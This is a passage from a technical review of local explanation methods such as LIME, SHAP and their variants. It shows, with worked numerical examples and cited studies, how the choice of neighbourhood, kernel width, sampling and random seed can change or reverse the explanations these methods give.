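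∫ x·f(x) dx / ∫ x² dx = (2h⁵/5 − 2h³) / (2h³/3) = 0.6h² − 3

A user at x = 0 wants a score of 2. The smallest change that achieves it is to move to x = −1. The table shows where she would move if she relied on the line instead.

| h | Slope of the line | Variation in the score that the line explains | Where the line reaches 2 | True score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.85 | 99.9% | −0.70 | 1.76 |
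| 1 | −2.4 | 98.8% | −0.83 | 1.92 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 24.7% | −3.33 | −27.0 |
| 2.24 | 0 | 0% | Nowhere | |
| 3 | +2.4 | 50.9% | +0.83 | −1.92 |

With h = 1 she gets almost what she wanted, but with h = 3 she moves in the wrong direction and ends up close to the lowest score nearby. At h ≈ 2.24 the line is flat, and she would conclude that the feature doesn't matter. Each line is correct in the sense that it is the best possible line for its own interval. The measure of fit doesn't reliably reveal the problem, because it rises again as the interval grows. At h = 4 the line explains 71% of the variation, and its slope is +6.6.

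Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to giving directions to a driver who asks which way is north. If she isn't going far, pointing is enough. If she is going further, a road that starts north may double back or come to a dead end. For a long journey, she should ignore the compass and take the road between cities. The best answer depends on how far she wants to go, which the person giving directions may not know.

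Wachter and colleagues also fit several lines to one curve, for a user who wants a score of −10 or lower. The narrowest fit matches the curve almost perfectly around the instance, but it reaches −10 at x = −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two wider fits are flat, so a user relying on them would conclude that no score except 0 is possible. Another reaches −10 near x = 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The counterfactual is x = 2.15. A small region isn't always safer, because it gives the right slope at the instance but the user's target may be far outside it. Wachter and colleagues concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, because a counterfactual would be just as useless to someone who wanted to know the slope.

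### The four choices in "near"

The lines above used an interval around x with equal weights, which fixed four choices at once: the neighbourhood's centre, the distribution of the sampled points, the distance measure, and the neighbourhood's width. In LIME these choices are separate, and any of them can change the sign of the slope.

If the interval has its centre at c instead of 0, the slope becomes 3c² − 3 + 0.6h². With h = 1, moving the centre from 0 to 1.5 changes the slope from −2.4 to +4.35. LIME's default can cause a similar shift. When the binning is off, the copies centre on the average of the data, but copies nearer x get larger weights, so the weighted copies centre between x and the average. At the default width, that centre is 36% of the way from x to the average with one feature and 85% with ten. With ten features, an explanation for an unusual applicant therefore mostly describes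 the model's behaviour around an average one.

The shape of the sampling distribution also matters, even when its centre and spread stay the same. For the cubic, points spread evenly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 give a slope of −1.2. Points from a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation give a slope of exactly 0, because a few of them fall far out, where the cubic climbs steeply.

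Measuring distance is a problem here, as it was in the search for the smallest change, and the bins complicate it further. Incomes of 30.1 and 39.9 count as identical because they share a bin, while 39.9 and 40.1 count as different. If the data include both numbers and categories, someone must also decide how much a mismatched category counts relative to a numerical difference. Kopper's seminar chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* cites a proposal to multiply the number of mismatched categories by the average standard deviation of the numerical features.

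The width is the choice people discuss most. Its default grows with the number of features, so adding features that the model ignores can change the explanation. For the cubic, with the binning off, the instance at the average of the data, and a standard deviation of 1.2, LIME's slope approaches −1.44 as the number of samples grows. Suppose we add nine features that the model ignores and keep the model, the instance and the data on the original feature the same. The width rises from 0.75 to 2.37 standard deviations, the weights along the original feature become flatter, and the slope changes to +0.67.

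Kopper ran LIME on models where he knew the right answer. In one test, a random forest had learned a wave-shaped curve whose slope near the chosen instance was about −4.5. LIME recovered that slope with a width of 0.08, but with a width of 2 it gave +0.64 on average. In a second test, one of three features had a slope of 5 below a certain value and no effect above it. LIME recovered the correct local slope only for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Larger widths gave roughly the average of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave coefficients that varied greatly between runs. When the true relationship was a straight line everywhere, which is the case that least needs explaining, any width that wasn't very small worked.

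### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's coefficients vary from run to run because the copies are random, but with enough copies they settle at fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived these values for the default tabular version. For any bounded model, their formula amounts to a difference between two averages:

coefficient of feature j = average output of the copies in x's bin for j − average output of the copies in the other bins for j

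Both averages use the kernel weights. The coefficient therefore compares bins, and its sign can differ from the slope's. Suppose a lender's score is income − debt − 30, and the average income of the copies in the four bins is 24, 35, 45 and 66. A's income of 38 puts her in the second bin. The other three average 45, so her coefficient for income is 35 − 45 = −10. A surrogate fitted to her actual income would have given +1. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw "income between 30 and 40: −10" might easily think that a higher income would hurt her.

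The formula also confirms some of what users hope for. If the model ignores a feature, its coefficient goes to zero. If the model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature:

coefficient of j = weight of j × (average value in x's bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

The kernel width doesn't appear in this formula, so for a linear model it has no effect on the default explanation, but the number of bins does. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance lies just above 0. With four bins, their averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the expression in brackets is about 3.3. With five bins, the instance falls in the middle one, whose average is 0. The other four together also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the feature's weight in the model. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten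 features, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

A badly chosen width can make a feature vanish in a simpler version of LIME, which they had analysed earlier. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, kept the bins but based the weights on the actual distance between a copy and the instance. If the data for a feature have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and x falls in a bin from q₁ to q₂, the coefficient is zero when the width ν satisfies

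ν² = σ² · (2x − q₁ − q₂) / (q₁ + q₂ − 2μ)

provided that the right-hand side is positive. As the width grows, the centre of the weighted copies moves from x towards μ, and at this width it passes the exact middle of the bin. The copies inside the bin then have the same average as the copies outside it, so the comparison between them gives zero. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an instance at 0.5 lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67, and the width that removes the feature is about 0.69.

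In their experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect on its output. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation but the first did not. They conclude that users shouldn't rely much on the size of a coefficient. The surrogate's prediction also generally differs from the model's at the instance itself, and using more copies doesn't remove this error.

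For nonlinear models, the width matters in the default version too. On a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that was negative at some widths and positive at others, and very small widths pushed every coefficient to zero. They therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. A large width makes the explanation stable but much less local, because all the weights approach 1 as the width grows, and the coefficient becomes a comparison between bins across the whole dataset.

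The bins also limit detail, because two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model scores them quite differently. Using more bins makes each one narrower, but it can also accidentally remove a feature, as the five-bin example shows.

Similar analyses exist for the text and image versions of LIME. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also derives the long-run coefficients, and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the coefficient of a superpixel is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients of its pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along the path from a baseline image to the actual image. LIME's explanation of an image can therefore depend on how the model behaves far from that image.

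### Shapley values and their reference population

SHAP has the same problem, although it is less obvious because SHAP has no kernel width. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The common version takes a random person as the baseline and replaces her feature values with those of the instance, one at a time and in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature's value is replaced. The baseline person can be anyone in the population.

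Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, illustrate this with a model that returns 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At x₂ = 2, the output is 8 if x₁ is positive and −4 otherwise. If both features follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Shapley value of x₁ at x₂ = 2 is 3.75 for every positive x₁. An instance at x₁ = 0.01, where a tiny change in x₁ would switch the output to −4, gets the same value as an instance at x₁ = 3, where no small change in x₁ matters. Tabular LIME also gave constant values on each side of the boundary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that LIME's weights depend on how many features keep their values, so points closer to the instance don't necessarily count for more.

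Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the procedure but draws the random person mostly from people similar to the instance. It does this by giving each of the same reference people a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the person's distance from the instance, measured only on the features that have not been replaced with the instance's values. In the example, x₁ then gets a smaller attribution the further the instance is from the boundary. At x₁ = 3, nearly all the neighbours also have a positive x₁, so replacing their x₁ with the instance's does not change the prediction.

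The two versions can give values with opposite signs. Suppose the cubic model's population is four people, at −3, 0, 1 and 2, with scores of −18, 0, −2 and 2. By completeness, the single feature's Shapley value is the score minus the average score of the reference population. For the person at 1, this is −2 − (−4.5) = +2.5. If only the people at 0, 1 and 2 count, with equal weight, it is −2 − 0 = −2. Her score is above the population's average but below her neighbours' average. In Lipton's terms, the two values have different foils.

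A local reference population also produces fewer unrealistic cases. Ordinary SHAP runs the model on mixtures of two people's features, and a mixture of two very different people may not resemble any real person. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show this with data that form a ring. Mixing the coordinates of two distant points on the ring often gives a point off the ring, where there was no training data, while mixing those of two close neighbours gives a point near it.

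But Neighbourhood SHAP also requires a choice of width, σ, and both extremes are unhelpful. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP. As σ approaches zero, so does every attribution, because the instance is then compared only with itself. A small width also makes the estimates more variable in regions with few data points. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths. This takes little extra computation, because a new width changes only the weights and the model doesn't have to run again.

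Even at a well-chosen width, a local attribution doesn't give the slope. For the cubic at x = 0, with a population spread symmetrically around 0, the neighbours' scores average 0, because those on the left score as much above 0 as those on the right score below it. The instance also scores 0, so Neighbourhood SHAP gives the feature a value of 0 at every width, although the slope there is −3. A user who wants a higher score can't tell from this value which way to move.

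## How the centre and size of the neighbourhood are chosen

LIME's default kernel width depends only on the number of features, so it is the same for every instance and for every model that uses those features. *Green LIME* (2025) found over a thousand articles about the method, but reports that researchers still disagree about how to set the width. It says a reasonable choice is difficult or even impossible when the shape of the model's decision surface is unknown. *BayLIME* (2020) described the best strategy then available as trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. Users who do this may keep whichever explanation agrees with what they already believed and reject a surprising one that could reveal a fault in the model.

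### Lines that follow the wrong boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed that LIME can miss the local boundary even in a simple case. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and ran LIME with its default settings on three instances in different places. The data have two features, so one can draw the boundary of LIME's surrogate, the line where its output is 0.5, next to the forest's boundary.

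The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three instances. For one instance, the nearest stretch of boundary suggested a downward slope, but LIME's line sloped up. The lines seemed to follow the overall division between the crescents. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME's sampling. Its copies come from the whole dataset, so a feature that matters everywhere can hide one that matters only near the instance.

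To measure the problem, they defined local fidelity as a number:

local fidelity of g at x = agreement between f and g on points drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around x

They expressed r as a share of the distance from x to the furthest case in the dataset. They measured agreement with the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. A perfect surrogate scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The ball is used only to test the surrogate, not to fit it. For all three instances, LIME's local fidelity was much worse in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what a local explanation should achieve.

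### Moving the centre to the boundary

Laugel and colleagues propose an alternative, Local Surrogate, which first looks for the nearest point in another class, using the search from Growing Spheres. It then draws points evenly from a ball around that boundary point, runs the model on them and fits a linear surrogate to the results.

Suppose the toy lender reports only its decisions, not its scores. It rejects every version of applicant A within a straight-line distance of 2.8, so a surrogate fitted in a smaller ball around her would have no approvals to learn from. The boundary point nearest to her has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. In a ball of radius 5 around that point, the lender approves half of the cases and rejects the other half, and a linear surrogate can recover the rule that income minus debt must be at least 30.

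Laugel and colleagues compared their method with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose width they reduced and tuned for each dataset. The table gives average local fidelity over the test cases, measured mostly in balls with a radius of 5% of the largest distance.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
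| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel width was almost enough on the half-moons, which have only two features, but on the credit data it closed only 0.03 of a gap of 0.18. On the tennis data the tuned version did slightly worse than the default, which is odd because a search over widths could have kept the default. Narrowing the kernel is not enough because it only reweights the points LIME has already drawn and adds no new ones near the boundary.

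The comparison somewhat favours Local Surrogate, because AUC measures how well a surrogate separates the classes. Local Surrogate learns to do this, while LIME fits the model's probabilities. AUC also requires both classes inside the ball, and a small ball around an instance far from the boundary contains only one. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure becomes less relevant when the ball is too small to reach the boundary. They used a radius of 0.3 for the training ball throughout, so their method chooses the centre but leaves the size to the user.

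### Why a very small width explains nothing

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME with an extremely narrow kernel often gives no explanation, instead of the slope at the instance. They explained a random forest trained on wine data, with the binning off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They attributed the zeros to the weights, because at 0.1 nearly all the weight was on the instance itself. A single point cannot determine a slope, since lines of every slope pass through it.

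*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) points out that LIME's ridge penalty makes the problem worse. When the perturbed copies of the input have little weight, errors on them add almost nothing to the loss, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients almost to zero.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a linear model with ten independent, normally distributed features and an instance at the average of the data. LIME draws 5,000 copies and uses its default penalty of 1. The instance itself always has a weight of 1.

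| Kernel width, in standard deviations | Combined weight of the 5,000 copies | Share of each true slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2,206 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 156 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.02% |

At a width of 0.5, the explanation shows about a quarter of each feature's real effect, and at 0.25 it shows almost none. The model is a straight line everywhere, so it does not cause this shrinkage. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty, since the copies' outputs come directly from the model and contain no noise to smooth out. This stops the shrinkage, but the slope still depends on the few copies that happen to lie close to the instance.

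A better remedy is to draw the copies at distances of about the chosen width and weight them equally, as S-LIME does. In the example above, the weighted copies at a width of 0.5 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If LIME drew its 5,000 copies directly from that curve, all of them would have full weight, and 99.9% of each slope would remain.

GLIME, a later variant, uses the same idea. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, describe it as building the weights into the sampling distribution. Apart from the effect of the penalty, this leaves the long-run coefficients as they were and reduces the number of copies needed to reach them. This may be why GLIME and LIME had the same average fit in their tests, an R² of 0.502. (R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for.)

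For images, S-LIME also fades each patch part of the way to black, whereas LIME either shows the patch or hides it completely. A smaller width means less fading. If the model is smooth, the coefficients approach the gradient as the width approaches zero. Gaudel and colleagues compared LIME and S-LIME, each at the width that gave it the best average fit.

| Model and data | S-LIME, average R² | LIME, average R² |
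|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small photographs | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| ResNet, brightness of stars over time | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Small neural network, reoffending | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression, reoffending | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Decision tree, reoffending | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The decision tree, by contrast, has a gradient of zero at nearly every point, so a very local S-LIME explanation correctly assigns no effect to any feature, which is useless. For such models, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger width or a rule-based explanation. S-LIME also cannot be used for text, because a word is either present or absent.

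The best width for the neural network that classified stars varied between instances. For three of them, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression on the same data, the same widths worked for every instance. A default formula based on the number of features can't account for these differences.

### Choosing the width by a target

OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, chooses a width separately for each instance. As the neighbourhood grows, a straight line usually fits the model less well, but the copies spread out, which makes the coefficients more stable across repeated runs on the same instance. The user therefore sets a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that still achieves it.

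Each run of LIME is random, so the fit, R², at a given width varies between runs. The search maximises a function that equals R² when R² is below the target T, and 2T − R² when it is above, so the function peaks at the width where R² equals T. A Bayesian optimiser searches for this peak, using earlier trials to decide which width to try next. On a four-processor laptop, this took about two minutes for each person in the medical example.

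That example used a model of the risk of death over twenty years, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people. With a target of 0.9, one more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points in the explanation for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points in the one for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation also needed a narrower neighbourhood, probably because the model curves more sharply there. Repeated explanations for that person agreed less well with each other. Because the two figures cover neighbourhoods of different widths, a doctor comparing them should see the widths too.

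The search relies on fit falling steadily as the width grows. Visani and colleagues checked this on a curve with one feature, but Gaudel and colleagues found that with LIME's usual settings the fit can be poor at small widths and may not rise or fall steadily. On the cubic curve, where the fit falls and then recovers, two widths meet a target of 0.5, and they give opposite slopes. A high target reduces this risk, but LIME's fit did not exceed about 0.6 at any width for the two wine instances whose fit Gaudel and colleagues plotted.

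### More than one point on the boundary

If the neighbourhood is centred on the nearest boundary point, the surrogate describes only that part of the boundary. For applicant A, it would describe the trade-off between income and debt but omit the approvals that start at savings of 25. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, object that capturing the relevant boundary may take several points in different directions.

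Poyiadzi and colleagues review several methods that search more widely. One of them, LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), generates artificial cases with an evolutionary algorithm. It runs one search for cases similar to the instance that get the same class, and another for similar cases that get a different class. It measures similarity by combining straight-line distance for numbers with simple matching for categories. LORE bases its rules on the resulting sample, which covers both sides of the boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues think this explores the boundary more thoroughly than sampling from a ball around one point, but find it unclear what "local" means for a sample made this way.

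Other methods are designed to keep the neighbourhood close to the data. LEAP estimates how many directions the data near the instance really vary in, and samples only along those directions. If income and debt rise together among A's neighbours, LEAP would mostly generate applicants with more of both. PALEX replaces a random subset of the instance's values with values from real cases, and gives more weight to cases that share frequent patterns with the instance. These choices make the copies more realistic, but don't ensure that any of them lie across the boundary.

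ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) uses adversarial attacks to find many boundary points. For applicant A, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Draw 150 points very close to A.
2. From each point, run an attack that looks for the smallest change that gets an approval.
3. From each approved point, run a second attack that looks for the smallest change that brings back the rejection.
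4. Fit a logistic regression to the 150 pairs of approved and rejected points.

The two points in each pair lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so the regression learns from a stretch of boundary with equal numbers of cases on each side. But all the attacks start near A, so they would probably all reach the income piece of the boundary and miss the savings piece.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets, with three neural networks for each. Its average R² was 0.906 with the best of four attacks, compared with 0.502 for LIME, and some version of ABLE had the best fit in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The best attack needs the model's gradients, but ABLE still averaged 0.831 with an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

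### Regions learned from what the model uses

A neighbourhood doesn't have to be a ball. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, divide the cases into groups for which the same features matter, even if the members of a group are far apart. They argue that LIME and Shapley values credit features that play no part in a prediction, and illustrate this with a model of six features:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

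Each feature is evenly distributed between −1 and 1. Consider an instance with x₁ = 0.2, x₃ = 0.9 and x₆ = −0.5. For this instance, x₃ has no effect on the model's output unless x₆ becomes positive. Its Shapley value is still 0.225, because x₆ is positive in half of the reference population. This is higher than the 0.15 for x₁, which the model does use.

The R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out Covariates) method trains one predictor on all the features and then, for each feature, another predictor without it. For each case, it records how much worse the prediction becomes when each feature is left out. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar lists of these importance scores. The explanation for a case is the average of the lists in its group.

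Amoukou and Brunel checked how many of the truly relevant features each method ranked at the top. They left out features such as x₆ that only decide which formula applies.

| Method | Formula above | With squares and roots | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, grouping by feature values instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
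| One ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this test, LIME and Shapley values were hardly more useful than a single feature ranking used for every input. But the test suits R-LOCO, which looks for regions, because all three models switch between separate formulas. When given the true regions, R-LOCO found 100%, 100% and 94% of the features, so most of its errors come from how it groups inputs into regions.

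Unlike a surrogate, R-LOCO shows only how much a feature matters, not in which direction. In an example from Amoukou and Brunel, the output is x₂ when x₁ is zero or positive, and −x₂ when x₁ is negative. Raising x₂ has opposite effects in the two halves, but the importance scores are identical, so R-LOCO wrongly merges them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the sign of each error to the list, which separates the halves in this example.

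### Local fidelity needs a region too

Nearly all of these methods are claimed to be more faithful to the model near the instance. Testing this requires choosing a region, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. For example, two simple explanations of applicant A's rejection are "income minus debt must be at least 30" and "savings must be at least 25".

| Test cases | First explanation is right | Second explanation is right |
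|---|---|---|
| A with incomes from 32 to 44, evenly spread | 100% | 83% |
| A with savings from 10 to 40, evenly spread | 50% | 100% |

Someone who believes that income is what matters near A will naturally test with the first set of cases, and the test will confirm the belief.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on points close to the instance, but tested each competing method on points drawn by that method's own sampling procedure. On the credit data, which have 23 features, ABLE's test points were within 0.2 of the instance, with each feature measured in standard deviations. LIME's default sampling typically draws points at least 4.8 away. A straight line fits almost any smooth model better over the smaller distance, so part of ABLE's advantage over LIME may come from an easier test. The R² figures for S-LIME have a similar weakness, because Gaudel and colleagues also measured each method's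 fit on its own neighbourhood.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explained a neural network's predictions of countries' life expectancy. They altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if the explanation is good. When they set features to zero, LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best. The results were consistent across datasets and models. LIME's neighbourhood in this analysis consists of copies of the input with some features set to zero, and SmoothGrad's consists of noisy copies, so both methods did best on the kind of change used to create their neighbourhoods.

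It is fairer to compare surrogates in a test region that none of them used for fitting. Laugel and colleagues tested every surrogate in the same small ball around the instance, although theirs had learned from a ball centred elsewhere. Another option is to compare surrogates on a model whose workings are known. S-LIME found all the features that a logistic regression trained on the reoffending data relied on, while LIME found 52% of them. This comparison doesn't depend on how well either surrogate fits its own neighbourhood. Gaudel and colleagues also found that surrogates tended to identify the largest number of relevant features at the widths where they fitted best, which gives some support to choosing a width by R².

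CLEAR, the method of White and d'Avila Garcez, measures the surrogate's error at a counterfactual, a point that matters to someone who wants a different decision. A distance function still determines which counterfactual is used.

### Whether there is a right neighbourhood

Researchers disagree about what they are looking for. Laugel and colleagues in 2018, and Khadka and colleagues, treat the part of the boundary nearest to the instance as the relevant region and try to sample it well. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that the field has proposed solutions before defining the problem. Renard and Laugel co-wrote that criticism three years after proposing Local Surrogate.

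Poyiadzi and colleagues want researchers to establish what the user needs, express that as a mathematical objective, and only then choose or design a method. They give the example of a customer refused credit. She may want to know how she differs from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator examining the same model may be looking for discrimination. The two need different information and therefore different neighbourhoods.

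The disagreement matters because two sensible neighbourhoods can give opposite answers, as with the cubic curve. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60, and an applicant's score depends on how many loans she has repaid.

| Loans repaid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 | 50 | 48 | 62 |

She has repaid one loan. A line through the scores for zero, one and two loans falls by 3.5 per loan, while a line through the two scores on either side of the boundary rises by 14. Both lines are correct, the first about what one more loan would do to her score and the second about what separates her from approval, so better sampling can't determine which one she needs.

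Han and colleagues turned this point into a theorem. They first showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all solve one problem:

minimise the average of L(f, g) over a neighbourhood Z around x, over all g in G

The methods differ only in the neighbourhood Z and the error measure L. Each simple model in the family G has a largest error over all inputs when it approximates the model f. Let d(f, G) be the smallest of these largest errors. For any explanation, however accurate on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least d(f, G). The paper calls this a "no free lunch" theorem and concludes that looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

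By definition, every simple model has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input. For example, let f(x) = |x| between −1 and 1, and let G contain all straight lines. The best line overall is flat at 0.5, and its error never exceeds 0.5. The line g(x) = x matches f exactly for every positive x but has an error of 2 at x = −1.

This rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but it doesn't show that the neighbourhoods people care about conflict, because the bad input may be one that nobody would ask about. So it is still reasonable to look for the best neighbourhood for a stated purpose, and Local Surrogate is a good candidate when the purpose is to describe the nearest part of the boundary.

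Han and colleagues also propose, as a minimum standard, that the explanation should reproduce the model if the model itself belongs to G. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient meet this standard for linear models with numerical features. The version of LIME that sets features to zero fails it, because it returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the score income − debt − 30, it would give applicant A +38 for income and −12 for debt, although an extra thousand of either changes the score by the same amount. The standard helps to choose between types of neighbourhood but is little help in choosing the size, since a linear model has the same weights in a neighbourhood of any size.

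A size can follow from an assumption about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, its value and gradient at one instance reveal nothing about its class at any finite set of other points. A limit on how fast the gradient can change makes the explanation informative. If the score rises by s per unit in some direction, and that slope can change by at most β per unit, then moving a distance t raises the score by at least

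s·t − β·t²/2

This is positive for every t below 2s/β. With s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, any move of less than 10 in that direction is certain to raise the score. However, β can rarely be determined for a large neural network, and no such β exists for decision trees because their output jumps.

A user who can't justify one size can look at several, as Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend in their study of coverage. At each radius on the half-moons, they fitted 500 surrogates, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, and plotted the average and spread of the coefficients. Such a plot shows where a coefficient is steady, depends on the sample, or changes sign. This takes many more runs of the model, and the user has to interpret a graph instead of a short list of weights. But even two sizes would be informative for the applicant with one repaid loan. The slope is −3.5 over zero to two loans and +1.9 over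 zero to three, so she would see that the effect of one more loan is a poor guide to the effect of two.

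## When a small change in the input or the settings changes the explanation

An applicant who asks twice why a lender rejected her can get two different explanations, even if the model and her data haven't changed. This happens because explanation methods have adjustable settings, and many also use random numbers. Her explanation can also change because her data have changed slightly, for example if she has saved a little more since she last asked. These cases need separate treatment, because when only the settings differ, the change in the explanation can't come from how the model treats her.

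### Different settings, same case

Widening the neighbourhood can reverse a slope, as it did for the cubic curve. Amoukou and Brunel measured how often this happens on German credit data, which describe 1,000 borrowers with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the borrowers and ran LIME on the rest, once with the kernel width set to the median distance between pairs of borrowers, a common rule of thumb, and once with half that width. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these were probably small coefficients that random sampling could have flipped anyway, and the figure doesn't separate the two effects. But neither width is obviously wrong, and a borrower couldn't tell which of her coefficients depended on the choice.

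LIME's explanations also vary when every setting stays the same, because each run draws new copies. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions are statistically equal. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain a random forest's prediction for one case in a breast cancer dataset 100 times, with 1,000 copies in each run and five features in each explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. The other two places went to different features in different runs. (Zhou, Hooker and Wang's own method, S-LIME, is unrelated to the method of the same name by Gaudel and colleagues.)

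Using more copies doesn't always solve the problem. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) explained the prediction for one image twice, with 16,384 copies each time, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which copies the computer draws. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where the index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of five image patches with three in common would score 3/7, or 0.43.

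*SAM* (2020) also finds that LIME's explanations of images change with the seed and the number of copies. It did not consistently find steadier explanations for classifiers trained to withstand small changes to pixels. A likely reason is that LIME hides whole patches, which these classifiers had not been trained to withstand.

How much an explanation varies also depends on the case. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each LIME explanation ten times for models of buildings' energy systems. The explanations were very consistent for a model that detects faults. For a neural network that predicts energy use, they varied more when the building was close to the boundary between two building types. A user who checks stability on only a few typical cases may therefore miss the cases where explanations vary most.

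### Why thousands of copies can be too few

Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. In the version of LIME they analyse, a copy with k hidden patches has a weight of exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. LIME hides each patch with a probability of one half, so a typical copy of an image with 20 patches has about ten hidden. At the default width of 0.25, such a copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only copies with very few hidden patches have any influence, and LIME rarely generates them.

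Their remedy, as noted earlier, is to build the weights into the sampling distribution. For images, the version called GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch visible with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The table applies both formulas to an image with 20 patches and 16,384 copies.

| Kernel width | Weight of a copy with one patch hidden | Copies with exactly one patch hidden: LIME | Copies with exactly one patch hidden: GLIME-Binomial |
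|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.3 on average | 0.04 on average |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 on average | About 4,200 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.3 on average | About 230 |

The improvement is very large at a width of 0.5. At 0.25, however, GLIME-Binomial would usually draw 16,384 exact copies of the original image, which give no information about what any patch contributes. So better sampling removes the random variation, but it can't correct for a width that is too small.

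According to Tan and colleagues, the result also depends on the reference value that replaces a hidden feature. For an image, this might be black, a blurred version of the patch, or the patch's average colour. With a single feature, LIME's coefficient is the score at x minus the score at the reference. For the cubic model x³ − 3x at x = 0, a reference of −1 gives a coefficient of −2, and a reference of 1 gives +2. All the copies lie between the instance and the reference, so the explanation covers only one side of the instance. Another version of GLIME avoids this by adding random noise to the instance in every direction, so it needs no reference.

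### Sampling that varies less

It is hard to know in advance how many copies are enough. Zhou and colleagues let a statistical test decide. Their method adds features to the explanation one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with whatever part of the model's output the earlier features leave unexplained. Before accepting the leading feature, it asks whether that feature would probably still beat the runner-up if the copies were drawn again. If the answer is no, the method increases the number of copies from n to

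n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_p expresses how clear the lead is, in standard errors, and Z_α is how clear it has to be. If the test requires 1.64 standard errors and the lead after 1,000 copies is only 0.84, the method needs about 3,800 copies. If the lead is 0.25, it needs about 43,000.

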